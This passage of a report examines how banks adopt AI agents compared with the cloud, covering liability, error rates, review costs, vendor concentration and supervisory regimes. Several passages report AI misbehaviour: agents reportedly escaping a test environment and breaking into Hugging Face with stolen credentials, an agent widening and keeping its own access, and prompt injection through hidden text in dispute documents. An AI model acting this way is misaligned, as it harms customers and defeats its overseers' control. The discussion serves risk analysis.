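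These questions are easy to answer for an agent that drafts letters. For one that settles card disputes by itself, the bank needs a limit on the size of refunds, a log of every record the agent fetched, a switch that stops it, and people to take over. If the agent settles 2,000 disputes a day and a handler takes 20 minutes over each, replacing it for a day takes about 90 handlers. A bank that has let those handlers go can still turn the agent off, but its customers will wait weeks for their refunds. Firms had the same problem with cloud exit plans, which they found easy to write and nearly impossible to test.

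In Europe the main worry is an attack or breakdown that stops a bank working. The Bank of England and the ECB are pressing banks to improve their recovery plans, and an executive at a large European bank told Reuters that major damage to banking and markets was possible within six months. The Bank of England and the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors risks to the EU financial system as a whole, both published reports in July on AI's risks to financial institutions, according to PYMNTS's *Banking Regulators Warn That AI Could Threaten Financial System* (2026). Much of the worry is about criminals using AI, so it would apply even to a bank with no agents. It may even lead banks to adopt agents for defence, since human staff are slow to respond to an automated attack.

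Twenty-six US state attorneys general from both parties bypassed the regulators and wrote to Congress on 24 September, asking it to regulate the AI industry immediately, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans with Comprehensive Framework* (2026). They warned of a potential threat to the financial system and cited an incident in July, when OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. They asked for federal oversight of safety testing, public findings after incidents, and full authority for states to enforce the law.

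Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, contrasted the attorneys general's letter to Congress with the federal banking agencies' decision to keep agents outside their guidance. The letter changes nothing for banks unless Congress acts. But attorneys general enforce consumer protection law in their own states, so a signatory could take action against a bank whose agent wrongly refuses thousands of refunds, even without new legislation.

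### Who answers and who pays

A bank is responsible for its agents' mistakes, as it is for a cloud provider's failures. A Canadian tribunal reasoned similarly about an airline in 2024, when it ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

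Individuals can be liable as well. In 2023 the PRA fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620 over his supervision of the supplier in the bank's failed 2018 migration. A British executive who approves an agent takes a similar personal risk, with less idea of how it might fail. They gain little if the agent saves the bank money, so they have good reason to insist on human approval even when the average result would be better without it.

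The bank will probably recover only a small part of its losses. Vendor contracts typically cap liability at 12 months of fees, according to the opinion piece in American Banker. Suppose a bank pays a vendor £500,000 a year, and the vendor's agent wrongly refuses 40,000 disputes worth £60 each because of a fault. Repaying the customers costs £2.4 million. The vendor owes at most £500,000, so the bank bears at least £1.9 million, plus the cost of reopening the cases and any fine. The vendor might also blame the bank's instructions or records, and such claims about agents are often difficult to disprove.

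Insurance may not fill the gap. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard clauses that exclude generative AI from commercial general liability policies. The effect on banks is limited because these policies mainly cover injury, property damage and offences like defamation. A bank that wrongly refused refunds would normally look to its professional liability cover. The exclusions are still a sign that insurers doubt they can price the risk.

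Cloud contracts also capped the provider's liability, and Capital One paid for its own breach, so responsibility for harm slowed banks' adoption of both technologies. It slows agents more because an agent can harm customers for months while every system runs normally, until somebody notices a pattern in the complaints. A cloud provider mostly harms customers when something breaks, which is obvious.

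Customers' own agents will complicate matters. If a customer gives an agent access to her account and it pays the wrong shop, she will probably say she never authorised the payment. American rules generally treat a payment as authorised if the customer gave the payer access to her account, but they were written with people in mind. Until someone settles whether they cover agents, banks have a reason to keep customers' agents out.

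### Errors that add up

An agent that is right 99% of the time at each step is much less reliable over a whole task. If a task has n steps, each with probability p of success, and one uncorrected error spoils the result, the chance of finishing correctly is pⁿ. At 99% per step, an agent would complete a 50-step task correctly about 60% of the time (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605).

| Success at each step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
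|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 59.9% | 7.7% | 0.0% |
| 99% | 90.4% | 60.5% | 13.4% |
| 99.9% | 99.0% | 95.1% | 81.9% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.5% | 98.0% |

To get all 50 steps of a task right 99% of the time, an agent could make only about one error in every 5,000 steps. A simple card dispute might take ten steps, but the agents JPMorgan planned, which work alone for an hour or two, would probably take hundreds.

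The formula is too pessimistic in most real cases because it assumes that nobody corrects errors. If the agent or the software around it corrects nine errors in ten, the error rate falls from 1% a step to 0.1%, and the 50-step task succeeds 95% of the time. Coding agents benefit most from this because they can test their own work. A bank can arrange similar checks elsewhere, for example by refusing any refund that differs from the disputed amount. But no test detects when an agent has believed the wrong side of a dispute, and the agent can't take back a letter once a customer has read it.

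The formula also assumes that errors are spread evenly. Suppose half of all cases are easy, with an error rate of 0.1% a step, and half are hard, with 1.9%. The average is still 1%, but the agent finishes 95% of the easy 50-step cases and 38% of the hard ones, or 67% overall. If the bank can tell the two apart, it can give the easy cases to the agent and the rest to people. Recognising hard cases is therefore worth at least as much as a better average, and the bank can learn very little about how well an agent does this from a vendor's single accuracy figure.

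Some harmful actions would not show up as errors. Galletti (2026), in *AI agents don't have to fail in order to cause major problems*, warned that an agent may do something unexpected while pursuing its assigned goal and create a weakness that is hard to spot at the time. For instance, an agent that cannot open a file might widen its own access to finish the job, then keep that access afterward.

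Mistakes also spread between agents when one agent's output is the next one's input. American Banker cited a finding by Galileo AI that one compromised agent had corrupted 87% of downstream decisions within four hours. Galileo benefits from alarming results because it sells tools for monitoring AI, and the figure depends on how closely its agents were connected, so it is a poor guide to any particular bank. The risk is still real. If one agent records the wrong date for a payment, a second may refuse the refund as out of time, and a third will write to the customer to explain the refusal.

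Cloud systems also have many parts that can fail, but spare machines help because two servers rarely break for the same reason. Two copies of one language model are likely to misread the same document in the same way, so running the agent twice helps much less.

### The cost of checking

Banks usually deal with unreliable agents by having a person check their work, which takes away much of the saving. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a handler who costs £30 an hour spends 20 minutes on each dispute, at a cost of £10. If an agent prepares the file for £1 and the handler needs eight minutes to read it properly, which costs £4, the bank now pays £5 a case. A better or cheaper model could then save at most £1 more per case unless the bank also did less checking.

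Whether a bank should check an agent's work depends on how much a mistake costs. If the agent is wrong in 3% of cases and the reviewer catches four in five of those mistakes, reviewing prevents a mistake in 2.4% of cases. At £4 a review, this is worthwhile only if the average mistake costs the bank more than about £167. On these figures, a bank should check every small-business loan and hardly any £60 refunds.

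However, this calculation leaves out customers' losses. If a bank wrongly refuses a customer a £60 refund and she gives up, she loses £60 and the bank loses nothing. A bank that counts only its own losses will therefore check too little where customers rarely complain, so supervisors have more reason to care about small refunds than the amounts suggest.

Checking a sample takes less time than checking every case. If a bank reviews 300 randomly chosen cases and finds no mistakes, it can be about 95% confident that the agent is wrong less than 1% of the time. At eight minutes a case, that review takes 40 hours. To show an error rate below 0.1% with the same confidence, the bank would need to review 3,000 cases without finding a mistake, which takes 400 hours, and it should start again whenever the vendor changes the model. Sampling measures how often the agent makes mistakes, but it doesn't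 catch the ones that affect customers whose cases weren't reviewed.

Handlers make mistakes too, and a bank that requires its agent to be perfect will never use it. But banks seldom measure their handlers' errors this carefully, so many have no human error rate to compare with the agent's. *Before giving AI agents power, bankers should ask questions* (Cao, 2026) suggested that banks work out how much they will delegate, what an error would lead to and who can intervene. A bank could do all three without knowing its human error rate, but it would be guessing whether the agent was an improvement.

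### Manipulation through text

A language model receives its instructions and its working material as one stream of text, and it has no fully reliable way to tell them apart. Someone who can get text in front of an agent may therefore be able to give it orders, an attack engineers call prompt injection. In a card dispute, for example, the shop supplies the proof of delivery. A dishonest shop could add a line in tiny white letters telling any AI system that reads the document to find in the shop's favour. A human handler wouldn't see the line, but the agent would read it along with the rest of the document.

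Developers have made their models more resistant to prompt injection, but Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that it may never be fully eliminated. An attacker can keep rewording the text until a version works, then send it to every bank that uses the same model. The life insurer in the Financial Stability Board's guidance had already encountered prompt injection in testing.

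The better defences do not depend on the model's judgement. The bank can have ordinary software reject any refund above £200 or any payment to a new account, whatever a document tells the agent to do. It can also split the work, so that the agent that reads outside documents cannot make payments and passes on only a few fixed fields, such as the date and the amount. These measures limit the damage from a successful attack, but they also limit what the agent can do. An agent that could read anything a customer sends and act freely on it would be more useful in a call centre, but also more dangerous.

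Banks also worried about the cloud's security, but Capital One could correct its firewall settings and know that it had fixed the vulnerability. A language model has no equivalent setting. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that the most advanced models are becoming harder to monitor, so banks cannot rely on watching for bad behaviour either.

### What pushes the other way

Banks often get agents through contracts they have already signed. A bank that rents its email and servers from Microsoft or Google can buy agents from the same company, which it has already examined and negotiated terms with. The bank can therefore skip most of the work that slowed banks' first cloud contracts. But a new feature in an old subscription may send the bank's data to a model developer that the bank has never assessed. Banks with good supplier registers will notice this, while others may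 not know until an examiner tells them.

Trying an agent is also cheap, and a bank can save money without first closing a data centre. It can give an agent 50 disputes a week, compare the agent's proposals with the handlers' decisions, and stop if the proposals are bad. With the invented figures above, a drafting agent saves £5 on the first case it handles, not counting the cost of connecting and testing it, which can be large. Even so, a bank can find out within weeks whether the idea is any good.

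Agents also don't have to wait for the core system to move to the cloud. Even if the core has no software connections, an agent may be able to use the same screens as the staff. This is slow and tends to break when a screen changes, but it is far easier than replacing a 40-year-old ledger. Bad records are a bigger problem for agents than they were for the move to the cloud, because an agent acts on what it reads. If two systems hold different addresses for a customer, somebody has to decide which one the agent should use.

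Skills are also a smaller obstacle. Banks need people who can test agents and design limits for them. Such people are scarce, but a bank can start with one team and doesn't have to retrain its whole IT department first. Staff who use a drafting agent need little training because they write to it in plain English.

These advantages are largest for drafting and internal work, and they largely explain why agents spread to so many banks so quickly. They help much less when a bank wants an agent to settle disputes alone, because a cheap trial with a familiar vendor does not show how the agent will behave over thousands of cases. The table shows how each limit affected large banks.

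| Brake | On the cloud | On agents | Strong for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier checks and contracts | Slowed the first migration most | Often already done for an existing vendor | Cloud |
| Unclear rules | Deterred some banks in the early years | Little effect on drafting, but favours human approval of decisions | Neither for drafting; agents for level 4 |
| Responsibility for failures | The bank answered, with limited recovery from the provider | The same, but harm can occur while systems run normally | Both, more for agents |
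| Old software | Kept most core systems on mainframes | Awkward connections, but no need to replace the core | Cloud |
| Paying for two systems | Delayed savings until a site closed | Small, since trials are cheap | Cloud |
| Scarce skills | Required retraining or hiring across IT | Required for testing and limits, in smaller numbers | Cloud |
| Errors over many steps | Engineers could compare old and new results | Reliability falls with each step | Agents |
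| Cost of human review | Mostly limited to the migration | Recurs with every case, and takes much of the saving | Agents |
| Security | Fear of breaches, mostly from faults a bank could fix | Manipulation through text, with no complete fix | Both, more for agents |

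## Dependence on a few vendors

Banks will often buy agents from the companies that already run their email or servers, and there are few such companies. Amazon, Microsoft and Google received a little over 60% of the world's spending on cloud infrastructure in 2025, according to the market research firm Synergy Research Group. Agents will probably make banks more dependent on these three, because agents from other vendors mostly run on the same three companies' servers. Banks have more choice of language model, and a model should be easier to replace than a cloud provider, though replacing one is harder than it looks.

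### How the cloud market became concentrated

Large cloud providers have lower costs than small ones. They spread the cost of designing servers, writing management software and hiring security engineers over many more customers. They also keep their machines busier, because customers need them at different hours. And they sell hundreds of ready-made services, such as databases and analytics tools, that a firm renting out plain servers can't match.

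Banks also had a reason to stay with the first big provider they chose, because they do most of the work of vetting a supplier only once. Supervisors wrote the outsourcing rules to make banks careful about suppliers, but the rules probably also protected the suppliers banks had chosen first.

Leaving a provider is also expensive. Providers have charged customers for moving data out and given discounts to those who commit to several years of spending. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority concluded in 2025 that fewer than 1% of customers switched provider each year. The EU's Data Act will ban switching charges from January 2027, but a bank will still have to rewrite any application that relies on a provider's proprietary database.

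Among the 340 financial firms that told the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance which clouds they used, 46% named Amazon, 29% Microsoft and 24% Google. Databricks came next with 4%. Fintechs preferred Amazon (57%) and traditional institutions preferred Microsoft (43%), which had been selling them office software for decades. The Centre estimated that the top three served more than 80% of the industry, and 14% of firms used no cloud provider, so hardly any firm can have rented only from a smaller one.

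### What euro-area banks spend on outsourcing

Since 2022, the ECB has collected registers of outsourcing contracts from the large banks it supervises. *Outsourcing register* (2024), an analysis of 109 banks at the end of 2022, counted 10,427 contracts with outside companies for critical functions. These involved 4,747 suppliers and a budget of €25.1 billion. About half of that budget went to 20 suppliers and about 90% to the top 300.

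All but one of the 109 banks used cloud services, and 103 used them for critical functions. The six cloud suppliers that served the most banks were Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Salesforce, Oracle and IBM. The average bank had 57 outside suppliers of critical functions, so a bank's own register can look diversified even though the banks together depend on a short list of companies.

A year later, half of the budget went to 30 suppliers, according to the ECB's *Outsourcing trends in the banking sector* (2025). The ECB described this as similar to the year before, so the change from 20 to 30 is not good evidence that banks were spreading their money more widely. The figures also cover more than computing, with technology services making up 47% of the outsourcing budget, payment services 10% and cash management 8%.

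Banks reported that 82% of the critical functions they had outsourced would be difficult or impossible to move to another supplier, up from 80%. Of those, 95% would also be difficult or impossible to bring back in-house. Banks therefore had no easy way to leave 78% of these arrangements. Most of these ratings were "difficult" rather than "impossible". In the earlier registers, banks rated only 5% of the contracts impossible to move to another supplier and 20% impossible to bring back. Banks rate their own contracts, but they have little reason to exaggerate the difficulty to their supervisor.

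Banks don't always monitor these suppliers closely. At the end of 2022, they reported that about 3,500 critical contracts, including some with companies in their own group, did not comply with the European outsourcing guidelines. They had not audited about 2,100 of those contracts in the previous three years.

### Why warnings did not spread banks out

Supervisors have warned about concentration risk through most of the cloud era, and were still doing so in 2026. Denis Beau, first deputy governor of the Bank of France, argued in a September speech, *Cybersécurité* (Beau, 2026), that financial firms were giving control to a few suppliers over whom they had little influence. Those suppliers, he said, could raise prices once a customer depended on them, or make it pay for features it didn't need. He recommended using several clouds, keeping critical applications on the bank's own servers, preparing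 for exit and using open-source software. Paperjam's *La BCE alerte sur la dépendance aux géants de l'IA* reported similar advice from the ECB in November, to map dependencies on AI and cloud suppliers and plan fallbacks across several providers and regions.

Many banks use several clouds, but usually for different jobs. One bank might keep its email with Microsoft and its mobile app with Amazon, and if Amazon fails, the app fails. To protect the app, the bank would have to run it on both clouds at once. Its engineers would then have to avoid tools that only one provider offers, keep two copies of the data constantly in sync, and know both systems well enough to repair either one at any hour. Banks judged this too complex, and copying data between clouds can cause failures. Exit plans don't help in an outage, because leaving takes months or years.

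The expected saving from a second cloud is often small too. Suppose, with invented figures, that keeping a payments system ready on a second cloud costs £4 million a year, and that the main provider fails for 14 hours once every five years. If the switch to the standby always works, it avoids 2.8 hours of outage a year, so it saves money only if an hour without payments costs the bank more than about £1.4 million.

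A bank making this calculation ignores the effect on everyone else. Suppose 20 banks each run their own data centre, and each centre fails on one random day a year. That makes 20 bank-days of outage a year, but two banks fail on the same day only about once every two years. If all 20 move to a single cloud that fails on one day in five years, the total drops to four bank-days a year, and each bank's customers are better off on average. But when the cloud fails, all 20 banks are down together, and customers can't fall back on another bank's card. Supervisors worry about that day, while each bank sensibly chooses the supplier that fails least often, which is probably the main reason that warnings achieved so little.

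A company can run on several clouds if it designs its software that way from the start. Form3, a British firm that processes payments for banks, runs its service across several clouds at once, and the British government now considers it a critical supplier, according to *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (Wraight, 2026). Form3's customers therefore depend less on any one cloud but more on Form3 itself.

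### The failures of 2024 and 2025

On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike, an American security company, sent its customers a faulty update. Its software works deep inside Windows, so the fault made computers crash, and restarting them led to another crash. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within an hour and a half, but it had already disabled 8.5 million machines, many of which technicians had to repair by hand. For part of the day, customers of Capitec, a large South African bank, could not pay by card or use cash machines or the mobile app. Some customers of the Commonwealth Bank of Australia could not make instant transfers. Parametrix, which sells insurance against outages, estimated the direct losses of the largest American banks at about $1.15 billion.

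Renting from two cloud providers would not have prevented this, because the common weak point was a security program that ran on banks' own computers as well as on rented ones. Banks had installed it partly to satisfy the people who inspect their security.

On 20 October 2025, two automated programs that maintain network addresses at Amazon Web Services interfered with each other and left a blank entry where the address of a widely used database should have been. The fault was in Amazon's Virginia region, and the resulting outage lasted about 14 hours. In Britain, customers of Lloyds, Halifax and Bank of Scotland had trouble using their accounts online. In the United States, the outage disrupted the payment app Venmo, the broker Robinhood and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. The fault affected British banks because some of Amazon's worldwide functions ran in Virginia and because other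 companies' software depended on that region. Choosing a data centre in London therefore protects a bank from faults elsewhere less than its managers might expect.

These were the most visible failures, but most failures still start inside the bank. Walker's *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows* (2026), an article on the first annual report under the EU's DORA, attributes about a third of technology failures at EU financial firms to third parties. EconoTimes' *ECB Warns Cyber Incidents at Tech Providers Could Hit Euro Area Banks* (2026) reports that about one in five cyber incidents at euro-area banks began with a supplier. Failures that start inside a bank rarely affect 20 banks at once, though.

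### The layers under an agent

An agent depends on more companies than the one that sold it. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, divide the supply of AI into chips, cloud services, training data, models and finished applications, as they explain in the Cambridge report. Training data matters mostly to the companies that build models. A bank running an agent relies on the other four:

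- The agent software connects the model to its tools. The bank may write it or buy it.
- The model usually runs on the service of an AI developer such as OpenAI, which charges by the amount of text.
- The cloud runs the model, and often the agent software too.
- The chips do the arithmetic. Nvidia designs most of them, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all of the most advanced ones.

An interruption in the chip supply would stop agents from spreading but would not shut down those already running. A failure in any of the other layers would stop an agent immediately.

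The same forces that concentrated the cloud market affect most of these layers. Building a leading model takes enormous amounts of computing, so few companies can do it, and the biggest can spread the cost over the most customers. Raconteur's *Banking on AI resilience* quotes minutes from the Bank of England's AI Consortium, which includes people from industry, that attribute concentration to the "underlying characteristics of AI provision", particularly in models and computing. Agent software is cheaper to write and has far more sellers. The Cambridge survey alone reached 146 AI vendors, and 41% of them sold only products tailored to finance.

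The Cambridge survey also gives the best available shares for models. It counted the firms that used each provider:

| Model provider | All financial firms | Fintechs | Traditional institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 76% | 85% | 64% |
| Google | 57% | 64% | 47% |
| Anthropic | 35% | 42% | 24% |
| Meta | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 15% | 24% |
| DeepSeek | 15% | 19% | 10% |
| None | 5% | 2% | 9% |

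The columns add up to far more than 100% because firms use several providers. On average, firms that used any model named nearly three model providers, while firms that used any cloud named about 1.3 cloud providers. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic received about 60% of the mentions of model providers, while Amazon, Microsoft and Google received nearly 90% of the mentions of cloud providers. By this measure, model use is clearly less concentrated among a few providers than cloud use.

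The survey did not measure how much work each model did. A bank whose staff write emails with ChatGPT and whose agents all run on Claude counts once for OpenAI and once for Anthropic, although losing Claude would hurt it much more. The Centre also expected the shares to have changed since it collected the answers.

### Two vendors, one weak point

A bank can buy from two vendors and still depend on one company. Suppose it uses vendor A's agent for card disputes and keeps vendor B's agent as a backup. A runs on Amazon's cloud and B runs on Microsoft's, and the bank's risk report lists two suppliers, but both agents send their requests to OpenAI's model.

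Invented failure rates show how much the shared model matters. Let the agent software be out of action on 0.2% of days, the cloud on 0.1% and the model on 0.5%. If s is the chance that the shared layer fails, and r is the chance that at least one of an agent's other layers fails, the chance that both agents are down on the same day is

P = s + (1 − s) × r²

If the two agents share a model, s is 0.5% and r is about 0.3%, so P is 0.501% and both fail on the same day nearly twice a year. If they use different models on the same cloud, this happens about once every two and a half years. If they share nothing, s is zero and r is about 0.8%, and it happens about once in 43 years. A backup that shares nothing with the first agent therefore protects very well, while one that uses the same model adds almost no protection.

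These figures cover only outages. Agents that run on the same model also share its mistakes, so one agent is a poor check on another, and an update from the developer can introduce the same new mistake into both at once.

AI vendors probably often share a cloud provider. In the Cambridge survey, 55% of AI vendors used Amazon's cloud. If vendors choose their cloud providers independently, a bank that buys agents from three of them has a 91% chance that at least one uses Amazon, and a 57% chance that two or more do. A bank can therefore depend on Amazon through its vendors even if it keeps all its own systems out of the cloud.

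It is hard for a bank to find out which models and clouds it depends on, because its contract is with the vendor. The ECB's registers show an average of four subcontractors per contract, and vendors can change them. The bank has to ask every vendor which models and clouds it uses and where any fallback runs.

### Whether a model is easier to replace than a cloud

A program uses a model by sending it text and receiving text back, so in the simplest case an engineer can switch models by changing an address and a few settings, whereas switching clouds means moving the data and the programs. Several developers support the same open standard for connecting models to tools, the Model Context Protocol, so a connection built for one model often works with another. Developers also retire old models regularly, which forces banks to practise replacing them, while few banks practise leaving Amazon's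 cloud.

But swapping the model changes the agent. The bank's engineers have adjusted the instructions over months to suit one model, and another may interpret them differently, so the bank has to test the agent again. The previous section put testing at 40 hours per agent to show an error rate below 1%, and 400 hours for 0.1%. A bank with 20 agents would need 800 hours at the lower standard, which ten reviewers working 35 hours a week could finish in a little over two weeks. At the higher standard it would need 8,000 hours, or about 23 weeks. The bank can therefore move drafting agents quickly, but moving agents that decide on customers' money could take months even if nothing goes wrong.

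Permissions and data tie a bank to its vendor more firmly than the model does. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all sell platforms for building agents. These platforms store each agent's permissions to use the bank's systems, its log of past actions and its index of the bank's documents. A platform may offer models from several developers. Claude, for instance, has been available through all three companies since late 2025. A bank on such a platform can change models fairly easily, but to leave the platform it would have to rebuild the permissions, the work its security staff will least want to rush.

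Beau saw a similar problem in using the most advanced models, such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos, for cyber defence. To get the full benefit, a bank often has to give the model very wide access to its systems, and in doing so it risks transferring the sector's knowledge to a few suppliers outside Europe. Dependence can also reduce a firm's ability to judge what it buys. Beau quoted a former head of the French state's digital services, who argued that an organisation that can no longer produce something can no longer buy it well. For example, a bank that has let its dispute handlers go will have trouble judging how well an AI agent does their work.

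On balance, models seem easier to replace than clouds, mainly because a bank can prepare a second one cheaply. A standby cloud needs a running copy of the whole system, while a standby model costs almost nothing until the bank uses it, apart from testing, which banks can afford for all but the most sensitive agents. But a bank gains little from a second model it hasn't tested beforehand, because no responsible manager would let an untested model decide refunds during an outage.

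Banks are likely to depend on a few vendors for AI agents, as they do for the cloud, mostly for the agent platforms and the computing under them. A handful of developers will probably supply the models too, but more banks will be able to use several models for the same job.

### Open-weight models

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the trained model itself, so a bank can download a copy and run it on its own machines or on any cloud. The developer can't withdraw that copy, raise its price or change it. If the bank keeps the same version, last year's test results still apply.

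In the Cambridge survey, 15% of financial firms used DeepSeek. Use was highest in sub-Saharan Africa (21% of firms) and in Asia and the Pacific (18%), and lowest in North America (10%), though the African figure is based on only eight firms. Low cost seems to be the main attraction. The survey did not cover whether firms ran the model themselves, and a firm that uses DeepSeek through another company's service depends on a supplier just as it would with OpenAI.

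A bank that runs its own model doesn't depend on the developer but still depends on other companies. Few banks own enough advanced chips to run a large model for thousands of staff, so many would rent them from the same three cloud providers. The strongest open-weight models trail the best closed ones by some months and come mainly from Chinese companies. American examiners have begun asking banks about Chinese technology. The bank must also find and fix the model's faults itself.

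An open-weight model is a more convincing standby. During an outage, a bank needs only a model good enough to sort incoming disputes and draft replies while people make the decisions. The bank can also run it on chips outside the cloud that its main agent uses, which removes the shared layer in the example above.

### Direct oversight of critical suppliers

A bank can check its own suppliers, but it can't see how many other banks depend on them, and it has no reason to pay to reduce those banks' risk. The EU and Britain have therefore given financial authorities direct power over critical third parties, which are suppliers that the financial sector as a whole depends on heavily. The United States has no list of critical third parties, though a 1962 law lets bank regulators examine companies that provide certain services to banks.

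In the EU, the three authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets designate critical technology suppliers under DORA. They start from the registers of technology contracts that financial firms must file, as ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains. They consider how important a supplier is to the financial system, which essential activities it supports and whether customers have alternatives. On 18 November 2025 they published their first list, with 19 companies. National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered 'critical' tech providers to financial sector* reports that it includes Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Bloomberg, IBM, the London Stock Exchange Group, Orange and Tata Consultancy Services. Oversight of the listed companies has been fully operational since January 2026,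 according to Eurofi's *Cyber and digital operational resilience* (2026).

Each supplier has one of the three authorities as its lead overseer. According to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026), the overseer can demand information, investigate, inspect the supplier's premises and issue recommendations. If a supplier refuses to cooperate, the overseer can charge it up to 1% of its average daily worldwide sales for each day of refusal, for up to six months. A company with sales of €365 billion a year could be charged up to €10 million a day.

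The recommendations are not binding. If a supplier rejects one, the overseer can make that public, and national supervisors can, as a last resort, order banks to suspend or end their use of the service. That threat is weak against the largest suppliers. Banks say they could not easily replace 82% of their critical outsourcing, so a sudden order to leave Microsoft would do more damage than most of the risks the overseer might be worried about. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) also reports doubts about regulators' control over the cloud providers, which could be limited because some of the listed companies are EU subsidiaries of American groups.

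In Britain the Treasury chooses the companies, usually on the regulators' recommendation, and the Bank of England, the PRA and the FCA oversee them together. The rules took effect on 1 January 2025, but the Treasury designated no companies for another 18 months. After the Amazon outage in October 2025, the chair of the House of Commons Treasury Committee asked the government why Amazon was not yet on the list. The first four designations took effect on 13 July 2026 and covered companies in the Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle groups, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026). On 17 November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, bringing the total to nine.

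These suppliers must manage the risks to their critical services and keep regulators and customers informed during major incidents. The regulators can criticise a supplier publicly and restrict its sales to financial firms. The regulators' authority covers only the resilience of particular services to British finance, so designation is not a licence or a certificate of quality. Banks remain responsible for their own suppliers under both regimes.

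Neither list includes a dedicated AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic, partly because the EU's first list drew on contracts that firms reported in spring 2025, when few banks used agents. Also, a bank that gets OpenAI's models through Microsoft has its contract with Microsoft, so OpenAI appears only as a subcontractor, if at all. Google is a partial exception, since it develops models and sells them through Google Cloud. Authorities elsewhere know even less. The Cambridge survey found that only a fraction of regulators collected data on financial firms' dependence on outside AI suppliers, and nearly half had no plans to start within two years.

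For now, European supervisors influence AI developers through the banks. On 31 July 2026, the three EU supervisory authorities told financial firms how to manage the risks from the most advanced models. According to the law firm Goodwin's *Frontier AI and DORA* (2026), the statement puts no new legal duties on developers. But DORA's contract terms on audits, incident reports, subcontractors and termination still apply to them indirectly, through their customers. Goodwin expected developers to face questioning like that cloud providers already face, including about their models' limitations and how they fail.

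At a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026, officials indicated that dedicated AI developers were likely to meet the criteria for direct oversight in future. According to Business Quarter, Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight, indicated that AI companies had expressed interest in joining, but nobody gave a timetable. If the authorities designate a developer, they will be able to examine how it handles outages, break-ins and the retirement of old models. Because DORA is a law about keeping services running, it would give them much less say over whether an agent's decisions are right.

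## Health care, government, insurance and energy

Hospitals, government agencies, insurers and electricity companies rent computing from the same few providers as banks, but under different rules, so comparing them with banks helps show which obstacles come from regulation in general and which are specific to banking. American hospitals adopted one kind of AI tool in about two years, while the rules for the North American power grid still keep nearly all large control systems off the cloud.

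### Privacy contracts in health care

The main American health privacy law, HIPAA, dates from 1996, before anyone sold cloud computing in its present form. It applies to hospitals, doctors and health insurers. Before any of them lets another company handle patients' records, the two must sign a "business associate agreement", in which the company promises to protect the records, report breaches and hold its subcontractors to the same terms.

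Hospitals and cloud providers used to disagree about whether HIPAA required a contract with a provider that stored only encrypted records and had no key to read them. The Department of Health and Human Services settled the question in October 2016 by saying that it did, according to the law firm ZwillGen (2016). The requirement also applied to any other provider that created, received, kept or transmitted electronic health records for a hospital, according to *OCR Releases HIPAA Guidance on Cloud*, a summary on the legal news site JD Supra. The department had already reached a settlement with one organisation that kept data on more than 3,000 people on a cloud server without a contract, according to JD Supra's *OCR Issues Guidance on HIPAA and Cloud Computing*.

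Signing such a contract takes much less work than a bank's outsourcing process. HIPAA requires a hospital to analyse the risks to its records, but not to write an exit plan or notify a supervisor. The large cloud providers also offer a standard agreement that a hospital can accept online.

No survey seems to have measured hospitals' cloud use the way Accenture measured banks', so it is hard to say how long their move took. The nearest substitute is their adoption of electronic health records. The share of American hospitals with at least a basic electronic record system rose from about 9% in 2008 to about 84% in 2015. In between, Congress offered extra payments to hospitals that adopted one and later cut payments to those that did not. On the S-curve used for banks, k is about 0.57, which means adoption takes nearly eight years to go from 10% to 90%. Banks' core systems, which matter about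 as much to a bank as records do to a hospital, are moving to the cloud several times more slowly. But many hospitals were replacing paper, so they had less old software to replace, and the government paid for part of the work.

### AI tools that write clinical notes

An AI scribe listens to a doctor's conversation with a patient and drafts the note for the patient's record. The doctor corrects the draft and signs it. A scribe resembles a drafting agent (level 1), though it isn't strictly an agent because it does one job and stops.

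The best count comes from *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026), by researchers at Emory University. It covers 2,784 American hospitals that used record software from Epic, the largest vendor. In June 2025, 1,744 of them (62.6%) belonged to a health system that was using or installing one of the 12 scribes in Epic's marketplace. This probably overstates actual use, because a health system that was installing a scribe at one site counted for all its hospitals. Epic's customers are only 42% of American hospitals, so if no other hospital had a scribe, the national share would be 27%.

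That is still quick for a product that, according to an opinion piece in the health technology publication HIT Consultant (2026), only a handful of health systems were testing about two years earlier. Fierce Healthcare's *Health system AI adoption surges in 2026 with execs reporting increased ROI* (2026) reported a survey in which 68% of health systems had adopted AI note-taking. Adoption had grown by 62% in a year, so it must have been about 42% the year before. This gives k = 1.08, or about four years from 10% to 90%. Banks and insurers initially adopted the cloud at nearly the same speed, with k = 0.95 on Capgemini's figures.

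Individual doctors have been slower to adopt AI than the organisations they work for. HIT Consultant reported that in a survey of more than 3,100 physicians by Doximity, an online network for doctors, the share using voice-based documentation rose from 20% to 29% in under a year. At that rate, the share would take up to nine years to go from 10% to 90%.

Many doctors who have a scribe leave it off for most visits. Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time* describes a study that compared more than 1,800 clinicians with scribes to 6,770 without. Only 32% of those with scribes used them for more than half of their visits. If that group used them for three visits in four and the rest for one in four, the average would be 41%. Applied to the 29% of physicians in Doximity's survey, that comes to about 12% of visits. The true share could be lower,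 because Doximity's figure may include older dictation tools. Banks' move to the cloud showed a similar but wider gap between how many adopted it and how much they used it.

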